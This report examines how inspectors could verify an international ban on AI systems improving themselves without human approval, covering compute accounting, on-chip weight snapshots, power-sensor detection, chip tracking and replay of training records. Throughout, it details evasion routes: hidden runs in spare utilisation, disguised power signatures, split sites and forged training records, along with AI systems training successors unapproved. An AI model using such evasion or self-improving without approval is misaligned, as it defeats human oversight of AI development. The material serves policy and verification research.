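# Verifying Training Runs and Verifying Models in International AI Agreements

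## What would inspectors have to confirm under a ban on unapproved AI self-improvement?

A self-improvement red line is a proposed international ban on AI systems that improve themselves, or build stronger successors, without human approval. Like an arms-control treaty, the ban would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Outside inspectors could examine the training run, which is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds). They could also test the resulting model to see what it can do and how it tends to behave.

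### The red line

Later proposals keep returning to wording from March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, held its second session in Beijing. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented their proposal on the second day to senior Chinese officials, who received it enthusiastically.

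The first of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that "No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ..." This covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a model would violate it by building a successor only as capable as itself without approval. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) extended the red line to a system that improves "itself or other AI systems", because the original wording arguably allowed one model to improve another that already existed.

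The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. Self-improvement appears in only one of its many examples, a ban on autonomous self-replication that covers systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers say that the campaign endorses no specific red line and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. The example is looser than the Beijing wording because it covers only significant improvement and does not require human assistance.

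The matter became more urgent in late 2026. On 24 September, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from a group of civil-society organisations, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same). It also urged them to set a common, independently verified threshold, because companies today set, measure and judge their own limits. Four days later, Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) asked states to invest in hardware verification that could support a future deal between the United States and China. On 30 November, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the AI company Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that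 model in research to make later models more capable.

To confirm that 14-day wait, an outsider would need to know when the training run ended and what the new model did inside the company during the following two weeks. Inspectors verifying a ban would face the same problem on a larger scale.

### What a violation consists of

To establish a violation, an inspector has to show that an improvement occurred, that an AI system made it, and that no human approved it.

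To confirm an improvement, inspectors would have to compare two models, either an earlier and a later version or, under the Beijing wording, the builder and what it built. Developers change their models all the time, and a new version can be better at mathematics and worse at something else. If a treaty kept the word "significantly", somebody would have to set a threshold. A developer or a model can also get better results from the same weights by using better tools and instructions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) point out in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that future systems might also improve their own hardware.

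AI systems can contribute to an improvement to different degrees. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and 17 described a similar progression from tools that speed up human researchers, to systems that handle parts of a project under human direction, to systems that carry out whole research cycles alone. AI systems already write code for the people who build them, so a ban on any AI contribution would stop ordinary work. But if the ban covered only full automation, it would allow a project in which a human picked the topic and a model did the rest. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson also asks how to tell routine AI development apart from recursive self-improvement.

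Inspectors cannot establish that an approval is missing by searching a data centre, so the practical course is to make the developer show that it was given. The IDAIS scientists leaned towards this approach. In Beijing they put the onus on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines, and later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* said that developers should demonstrate this to domestic authorities. It is less clear what a developer should have to produce, because, as Clymer and colleagues note, the field has no settled criteria for meaningful human approval. A manager who signs off on a change she does not understand, for example, has approved it only nominally.

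### How developers make a model, and where inspectors could look

Developing a large language model starts with pretraining. The developer takes a network whose weights are random numbers and trains it on an enormous body of text. At each step, the model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. Over a very large number of steps, the model learns a good deal of language, facts and reasoning. For the most advanced models, this takes computing on a scale that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months.

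Fine-tuning comes next and works similarly, but it uses a much smaller set of examples that the developer has chosen, for instance to teach the model to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change the weights, so each counts as a training run under the red line.

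During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Checkpoints let the developer recover from a crash, and they also serve as starting points for new models. The developer can fine-tune the same checkpoint in different ways to produce several models, and can return to it a year later. For an inspector, training is therefore closer to a family tree of models than to one run that produces one model.

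Finally, the developer tests the model and either releases it to the public or keeps it for its own staff. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies and governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research ability for themselves. The most common reasons were competitive advantage and scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers are not available for research. One participant expected companies to train a strong base model, keep it, and sell cheaper models that learn from it. The sample is small and probably skewed, since 157 of the 182 people approached did not take part, and several participants thought the need for revenue would push companies toward public release. Even so, the interviews are a reason not to assume that the model a company sells is the one doing its research.

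Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors who checked only public products would miss everything a developer runs in private, including unsafe research. A dishonest developer might also recognise an inspector's questions and arrange for harmless answers.

A model used inside the company can help with the next training run by writing its code, generating its data, or grading attempts during reinforcement learning. The self-improvement red line concerns who controls this use of models in training.

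Inspectors can check compliance at two points on this path, the training run and the resulting model. They can examine the chips, data, code and checkpoints used in the run, and the model's abilities and behaviour, however it was trained. The Beijing statement includes early versions of both checks. Its signatories wanted governments to register training runs and models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and wanted rigorous tests of whether a system could cross the statement's red lines.

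### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues offer the most careful breakdown of what such inspectors would have to do. Their working paper, from the American research institute RAND, has not yet been formally peer reviewed, and much of the technology it describes does not yet exist in tested form. But the breakdown is a matter of logic and does not depend on that technology.

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it complied, and the verifier is the party that checks. The prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be another government or a third party. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency has acted as an outside verifier. The prover first declares, confidentially,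 which large groups of chips it owns and what it used them for, including details of weights, data and training code. The verifier then checks that these declarations are accurate and complete. A prover can refuse to cooperate, but the parties can agree in advance to treat refusal as a sign of guilt.

Suppose a developer declares that it used a 20,000-chip data centre from January to April to train one model, and that it now runs this model for its customers. The verifier must confirm four claims, and confirming each one rules out a different way of cheating.

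- 1.A, declared activities happened as claimed. The developer might hand over a tidy training program that its engineers wrote, while the chips in fact ran a version that one of its models had rewritten.
- 1.B, declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires. Here the developer tells the truth and breaks the rule anyway. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, a developer openly declares a deployment and hopes the verifier will not notice that it lacked a required approval.
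- 2.A, declared chips did nothing else on a large scale. The declared run might have needed only 12,000 of the 20,000 chips, while the other 8,000 trained an unreported successor.
- 2.B, no hidden chips exist in quantities that matter. The developer might own a second data centre that it never declared, an unreported cluster inside a known building, or thousands of chips scattered over many sites.

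If all four claims are true, everything on the declared list complies and nothing is missing from it, which leaves no room for a large violation. In practice the verifier will be less than certain of each claim, and the regime is only as strong as the weakest one. If a cheat faces a 90 per cent chance of detection on three of the claims and 20 per cent on the fourth, it will cheat on the fourth, and the regime's real detection rate will be about 20 per cent, however much the parties spend on the other three. A cheat could also split a violation between declared and undeclared activity, keeping each just under the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the limit in each category so that the sum stays under the intended total.

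The claims inspectors need to confirm depend on whether they verify the training run or the model. To verify the training run, they need to know that it happened as the developer described (1.A), that the same chips had no spare capacity for another run (2.A), and that no other chips were at work elsewhere (2.B). If the rule also limits the data or code in the run, they need part of 1.B too, because Baker and colleagues say a verifier may have to check the properties of data and code.

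Inspectors who test a model against the rule must confirm more than 1.B, because the result holds only for the model they tested. Unless the other claims hold, they cannot tell whether this model came out of the declared run, whether it is the one now doing the company's research, or whether a stronger one exists at a site they don't know about. Baker and colleagues word 1.B so that it assumes 1.A is already settled, and they note that a verifier with a perfect set of tests could still be unaware of hidden models that it should be testing. A complete check of models therefore depends partly on checking training runs and computing power.

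The framework covers only large-scale computing, which limits its use for verifying a ban on self-improvement. For example, Baker and colleagues' methods could in principle verify that 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data complies with a rule, but not necessarily that all of it does, because a small amount of computing is enough to break the stricter rule. A short fine-tuning run in which a model adjusts its own successor could be that small. New ideas need not involve a large run, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers whistleblowers and automated code reviews as ways to police research directly.

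### A technical rule and the goal behind it

Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying compliance with a rule from achieving the rule's purpose. Inspectors can confirm technical facts, such as that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations or that the model scores below Y on a given test. Their framework leaves open whether such limits keep anyone safe, which requires a separate analysis.

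The Beijing sentence is a goal in this sense, and nobody can check compliance with it until someone turns it into rules. One rule might be that no training run above 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) may start without a named official's signature. Inspectors with good access to the chips might verify that rule almost perfectly. But a model could still improve its successor in a run just under the threshold, or the official could approve every run without reviewing it. The rule would also delay large runs in which humans did all the research. A rule for the resulting model, such as a maximum score on a test of AI research skill, has a similar weakness, since a model may score below the limit and still be able to do the work the test was meant to represent.

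Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because chips get faster and training methods more efficient, so the same result takes less hardware each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They propose setting cautious thresholds where precise ones are impossible, reviewing them regularly, and using verification mainly to monitor the most advanced systems while others prepare defences.

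The choice of rule also affects what inspectors examine. The Beijing statement says that no system "should be able to" improve itself without approval, which, read literally, is a limit on ability. Under a treaty with that limit, inspectors would examine the model to find out what it could do if allowed. If the treaty instead banned the act, an AI system changing weights or building a successor without approval, they would first examine the training run, where the act takes place.

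## Can inspectors confirm how much computing power went into training, and that no run was hidden?

If a treaty forbids AI systems from training successors without approval, inspectors need to know which training runs took place and how large each one was. They can estimate a run's size from what the developer declares about the model, and separately from the chips used. If the two estimates differ, inspectors have a reason to ask questions.

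### Two estimates of one run

To work from the declaration, inspectors need the number of parameters in the model (its individual weights) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trained on. When a model reads a token, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. In training they must also work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which adds another 4 FLOP. Hence:

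Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate from the hardware is:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer also declares that it used 50,000 chips for 42 days (3.63 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, and that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. The second formula gives 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.63 × 10^6, or about 7.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within 1 per cent.

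The match depends on the utilisation figure, which the developer supplied. If the chips ran at 45 per cent, they did about 9 × 10^24 FLOP that the declaration does not account for. This is only an eighth of the declared run, but it would be enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, nearly 30 times. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

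An honest developer may have a gap too. Chips repeat work after a crash and sometimes recalculate intermediate results to save memory, so they perform more operations than the first formula counts. In some models, only part of the network is active for each token, so inspectors who count every parameter will overestimate the computation in the run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could extend this comparison to a whole data centre, a method known as compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Scher and Thiergart wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most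 likely kill everyone. MIRI wants an international agreement, which gives it a reason to be optimistic about verification, yet the report calls this particular goal difficult. In the example above, even if only the utilisation figure in the register were false, the operator would still be hiding enough computing power to train GPT-3 30 times.

### Shavit's design: log the weights, sample the chips, track the supply

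Shavit proposed a way to catch a hidden run without estimating utilisation. Any chip used in training has to hold weights in its memory, and the method relies on this. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers spread its weights over many, and each chip holds a slice that changes with every training step.

In this design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments and copies the chip's slice of the model's weights into the operator's storage. It also computes a hash, a short code that matches only that exact slice, and saves it where the operator cannot change it. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could prepare for it.

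Inspectors then choose chips at random from a list of all the chips the operator owns. They check each chip's serial number to confirm that the operator still has the chip and has not resold it. They also read the saved hashes and look for physical tampering. They can do this inside the data centre, or the operator can send the chips to a neutral site. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its software protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspector would notice.

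For each hashed snapshot, the operator would have to produce the weights and a training record that accounts for them. Inspectors would replay parts of the record to check that it is genuine. If the operator could not explain a snapshot, inspectors would treat it as evidence of an undeclared run.

All this assumes that the list of chips is complete. The countries that make the chips therefore track each one from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

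### How many chips would inspectors need to sample?

If a violation involved a fraction f of the chips on the list, and inspectors sample n chips from the list at random, the chance that they miss it is (1−f)^n. If the violation involved 1 per cent of the chips, 230 samples leave about a 10 per cent chance of missing it. At 0.1 per cent, inspectors need about 2,300 samples to get the same chance. A run of a given size involves a smaller fraction of a larger stock, so inspectors need more samples when the stock is larger.

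Shavit's own calculation also allows for chips that took part in a run but happened not to save a snapshot. He assumes each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips in a 30-day run would have saved at least one. The table gives his estimates of how many samples inspectors would need each year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days.

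| Training run | FLOP | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected 1-trillion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected 10-trillion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

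The unexplained 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the example is close to the figure in the 280-billion-parameter row. If a developer with 100,000 chips had done that computation on a separate group of them, inspectors would need 800 to 900 samples a year to catch it.

Inspectors would need to sample far fewer chips if the developer had fitted the hidden run into spare time on the same 50,000 chips. The hidden weights would then occupy each chip for about a ninth of its working time. Each chip would save about four snapshots over 42 days, so more than a third of the chips would hold at least one snapshot of the hidden weights. A random sample of ten chips would miss all of these only about 1 per cent of the time. Snapshots can therefore expose a hidden run that compute accounting could not distinguish from error in the utilisation estimate.

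Shavit estimated how many inspectors would be needed worldwide. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, they would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that is 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so the world total has probably passed 10 million since Shavit wrote, and the number of inspectors would have to rise in proportion.

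Some of Shavit's assumptions are cautious. He assumes that chips train at peak speed, so a run uses as few chips as possible and is as hard as possible to find. Other assumptions favour the inspectors. The sample sizes apply only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before a run crosses the limit does not prove a violation. Several companies could also pool their chips, each contributing too few to stand out. Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as a single stock, which is practical only for the largest runs.

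The practical obstacle is that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Data-centre chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to recognise which jobs are AI training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt a share of the chips from logging, so the guarantee would cover only the chips the operator agreed to have monitored.

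### Four ways to observe the chips

Snapshots are one form of on-chip logging. Inspectors could also tap the network between chips, attach sensors that measure power and other physical signals, or visit the data centre and count the hardware. The table draws on assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, and on measurements from 2026.

| Method | What it measures | Error | Does it exist today? | Does it fit installed chips? |
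| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-chip logging | What the chip computed, from its own records | Potentially the smallest, if nobody has tampered with the chip | In versions that a state could probably break | Often not, though a secure processor added beside the chip might |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips, servers or racks | No measured figure | As a design | Simpler versions yes, the strongest no |
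| Power and other analog sensors | Electricity use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Large for the amount of computing, smaller for the type | In laboratory tests | Yes |
| Physical inspection | The number, type and location of chips | Depends on the number of samples, and does not cover what the chips do | Yes | Yes |

**On-chip logging.** Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually have the smallest margin of error, since every other method infers a chip's activity from the outside. But they doubt the security of current chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module, and Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies during 2024. A permanent design flaw could be fixed only by replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

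Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that properly secured new chips were at least two years away and would then take more than another year to make up most of the world's stock. They thought it might be quicker to fit a separate secure processor beside an existing chip, inside a tamper-proof case. They estimated that a version that reports the chip's location would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, still describes chip security as unable to stop a well-resourced attacker.

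Nvidia's chips already report simpler measurements, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and trained a program to recognise training. It classified 98.2 per cent of the recordings correctly and mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. When they disguised the training in ways that the program had not been trained on, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. They assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings. That is reasonable for a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, but a government that owns the chips could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it, and that protection does not yet exist.

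**Network taps.** Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data at every step. A tap would record a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors would check whether the sample fits the declared work. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the method of analysis as open problems, so nobody can yet quantify the error. Taps can also capture sensitive data, so developers will find them harder to accept than power meters.

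Inspectors could estimate how much computing a data centre did from the electricity it used. A meter on the supply cable is cheap and easy to add, and the operator does not control it. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used should put an upper limit on the computing done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how tight that limit is. The energy an operation uses depends on the chip's settings, the format of the numbers and even their values, all of which the operator chooses. A small amount of energy-intensive computing can therefore use as much electricity as a larger amount of energy-efficient computing.

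In the worst case calculated for Nvidia's A100 chips, a power reading could not rule out a hidden workload equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster than the declared one. This upper bound assumes that a cheat can push every factor to its most favourable value at once, which may be impossible in practice. However, a schedule designed to match the expected energy could still hide at least 0.41 times the machine's full-speed capacity. With the most additional checks, including the right to re-run the declared work under known conditions, the largest hidden workload that could not be ruled out fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

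The 50,000 chips in the example could have done about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 42 days at full speed. If the A100 results applied to these chips, a share of 0.41 would leave room for a second run as large as the declared one. Even a share of 0.059 would leave about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the amount that the five-point error in utilisation represents.

**Power as a sign of training.** The total also does not show what kind of computing took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes in its section on monitoring that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Changes in power draw over time are more informative. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

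In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm in simulated data. Two meter readings a second were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but the method still detected at least 87 per cent of disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguises that worked required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

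These disguises roughly double to quadruple the cost of a run, which is encouraging but may not be enough to deter a state. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations several orders of magnitude more expensive, for example by making a prohibited run take over 100 times as long. The simulation also covers only training in which the chips work in step, and it assumes that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths out the power supply. Some data centres may install equipment that does this to help the electricity grid, and inspectors would then have to put a meter closer to the chips. At a site with permission to train one model, the meter would pick up the permitted run, but inspectors could not tell from it whether there was a second.

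A sensor on a single chip picks up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the result for the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule after seeing where the detector failed, so the lower figures better indicate how it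 would handle an unforeseen disguise.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the permitted work on one H200 and had a program flag anything that looked different, so he did not need to guess how training might be disguised. The program caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among ordinary inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring 50,000 chips would produce more than 5,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to sample chips or combine their signals. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, which inspectors would have to supervise closely. When Kimpson included a small amount of training in the recording, the monitor began to miss hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. He tested only one chip and a model with 168 million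 parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of the one in the example.

**Physical inspection.** Inspectors can do this now. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, and MIRI says that visits to count chips, check for tampering and set up cameras could start almost immediately. The obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreign inspectors into sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart argue that generous access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Counting the chips in a hall sets an upper limit on how much computing they can do, though it doesn't show what they are computing. Every other estimate in this section depends on that count.

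### Why it is harder to show that nothing else happened

A developer needs good evidence about a declared run to show that it took place. To show that no other run took place, it has to account for every chip it owns throughout the period, including chips it says were idle or serving customers. Another run could have happened during any gap in this account, whereas a gap in the records for one declared run weakens only the evidence about that run.

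Chips that serve customers are the largest part of this problem, because most of them can also train models. A company might truthfully declare that a data centre runs a chatbot, then use the same chips for training at night, when fewer people are online. The chip count would be right, the chatbot would exist, and customers would notice nothing. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing hour by hour.

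If the company used the chips for pretraining, inspectors could look for several signs. The weights in memory would change from one snapshot to the next, whereas a finished model's weights stay the same. The chips would also exchange far more data than they would when running a finished model, and their power use would probably show the pattern typical of training.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction much less clear, because the model has to generate a large number of attempts to train on. Training on a token takes more arithmetic than generating one, about 6 FLOP per parameter compared with 2. But the chips usually spend most of the run generating text, just as they would for a customer, because the model has to produce each answer one token after another and the developer may discard many of the attempts.

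A developer can even use separate chips to generate the attempts and to learn from them. The chips that generate attempts look like an ordinary chatbot service, except that they regularly receive new weights and send their output to the chips that do the learning. Weight snapshots could reveal this, and perhaps network taps could too, but a power sensor is less likely to. Gargiulo and Kulp trained their detector on fine-tuning, and Kimpson also tested fine-tuning, so we can't infer from their success rates how well a sensor would recognise reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pretraining, and acknowledged that international rules may later have to focus on inference and the later stages of training.

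This is a serious gap for a ban on self-improvement. When a model writes practice problems for its successor, attempts them and grades the results, almost every step is inference. Inspectors who approved a data centre because it "only runs inference" could be approving most of the process the treaty was meant to control.

One response is to limit what the chips can do, so inspectors have less to detect. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data connections especially promising. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside, which can send text to users but can't support efficient participation in a large training run. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see code. The limit would work less well against reinforcement learning, because a group that only writes attempts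 at tasks mostly sends out text and needs a large transfer only when it receives new weights. It would also become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.

MIRI suggests making chips that can run models but not train them. Several companies already sell chips designed for inference, but a determined state might manage to train on them anyway, so manufacturers would have to design new ones to prevent it. Even the new chips could still be used in a reinforcement-learning run, to generate the attempts that the model learns from.

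### Chips that nobody declared

Random sampling cannot detect a run that used only chips missing from the list. For a run in a secret data centre, f is zero, so the chance of missing it stays at 100 per cent however many declared chips the inspectors open.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on specialised machines that few companies can supply. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the production line and keep track of them until someone destroys them. Chips already in use are harder to track because millions exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. Sales records, self-reporting and intelligence could locate many of them, but a state that bought chips before the agreement might hide some.

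A single large site would be difficult to hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's model of a data centre assumes up to 1.1 kilowatts per chip, so the 50,000 chips in the example would draw about 55 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work above roughly that number of chips. But a developer could divide the run among ten sites connected over long distances, each with 5,000 chips drawing 5 or 6 megawatts. This is less efficient, which is one reason companies prefer large sites today. A state deliberately breaking a treaty might accept the inefficiency, so Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well. They would also like governments to gather AI chips in a few places, so that there are fewer buildings to monitor. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

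For the rest, a treaty would depend on people, such as intelligence officers, who can recruit sources, study electricity grids, intercept communications and break into computer systems. They don't need the other side's permission, and they already use these methods to monitor other kinds of weapons. But their findings are hard to use in public, because a government that accuses another of running a secret data centre may be unwilling to say how it knows. Other countries then have to decide whether to believe the accusation. Baker and colleagues describe this method's effectiveness as unclear.

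Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and whistleblowers can report things no sensor would pick up, such as an order to leave a building off the list. Baker and colleagues have in mind a confidential channel to the inspectors, limited to violations of the agreement, with protection against retaliation by the whistleblower's own government. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. Both methods depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

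The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of the chance that nobody reports a secret run. If 200 people know about the run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. The true figure could be much higher, because people do not decide independently and a government would choose them for their loyalty and watch them closely. If only 20 people know, the chance of silence rises to 82 per cent, even on the same optimistic assumption. AI systems that write the code, run the experiments and manage the training would reduce the number of people who have to know, so whistleblowers may be least useful for the highly automated projects that the red line is meant to stop.

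## Can training records prove that a model was trained as declared?

Compute accounting can show how many operations a data centre performed, but two runs of the same size can produce very different models. To check what happened in a declared run, inspectors need a training record, which contains the training data in the order they were used, the training code, the settings (such as how far each step may move the weights) and the checkpoints. In Shavit's design, the developer has to produce a record for every snapshot of weights that inspectors find on a chip. Small runs need records too. Shavit points out that inspectors can't tell from part of a model's weights how large the training run was.

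### Replaying part of a run

A dishonest developer could invent the files that make up a training record. Inspectors can test the record by repeating the training. If they start from the same weights and run the same code on the same data, they should get nearly the same new weights. Repeating every run in full would be far too expensive. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined.

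Inspectors therefore replay a sample of the training run. They pick a checkpoint at random, train from it on the data that the record lists next, and compare the result with the next recorded checkpoint.

If verifiers replay each step with 1 per cent probability, they miss a deviation of k steps with probability 0.99^k, by the same sampling formula as for chips. They would miss a 300-step deviation about 5 per cent of the time and a 10-step deviation about 90 per cent of the time. To catch the 10-step deviation 90 per cent of the time, they would have to replay about 21 per cent of the run.

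In the earlier example, a developer trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. If each step covered 30 million tokens, the run had a million steps. Replaying 1 per cent of them would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train GPT-3. The 10 steps that inspectors would probably miss could contain 300 million tokens of undeclared text, which is more than enough for fine-tuning.

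Storage also limits what inspectors can check. To replay a single step, they need the weights from just before it and usually the optimiser state, the running averages that the training program uses to decide how much to change each weight. With two averages per weight and 4 bytes per number, one full checkpoint of the example model would be 4.8 terabytes, so the developer could not keep a million of them. If it saved one every 1,000 steps, inspectors would have to replay stretches of 1,000 steps. A cheat who put all 300 false steps into one stretch would then escape 99 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent figure applies only if inspectors can pick out single steps or the cheat spreads the false steps over 300 different stretches.

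### How researchers forged the first proofs

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of replay in 2021 and called it proof of learning. They intended it to settle disputes over who owned a model, because a thief who copied the finished weights would not have the checkpoints that led to them. In Shavit's account, the verifier checks that the starting weights look random, retrains between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and accepts the record if the results are close enough.

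Choi and colleagues summarise ways to forge these proofs that other researchers published in 2022. One was to choose starting weights that looked random but were already close to the finished model. In another, a forger who knew the current weights could slightly distort or rearrange the training examples so that the next update moved the weights in a chosen direction. Replay can't expose a forgery like this, because the false data do lead to the next checkpoint. For small networks, one team also forged records that supported false claims about which data the networks had learned from.

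Proof of learning only has to withstand a forger who uses less computing than the original training run, but inspectors enforcing a treaty would face a more capable one. Shavit expects that a treaty violator might be willing to use twice as much computing as the original run, and the violator would also have the true record to work from. But it would have to hand over its false record before knowing which tests the inspectors will use. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of these tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

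### Tying the data to the weights

Choi and colleagues designed two defences against forged records. The first uses the seed, a number from which a training program generates all its "random" choices. The developer has to calculate the seed from a hash of the entire dataset, then use it to set the starting weights and the order of the data. If a forger changes one character in one document, the seed, the starting weights and the data order all change. The forger therefore can't choose convenient starting weights. It also can't design an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows what the weights will be when the model reaches that example.

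The second defence uses the fact that a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage using the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts a text:

Memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on the training text

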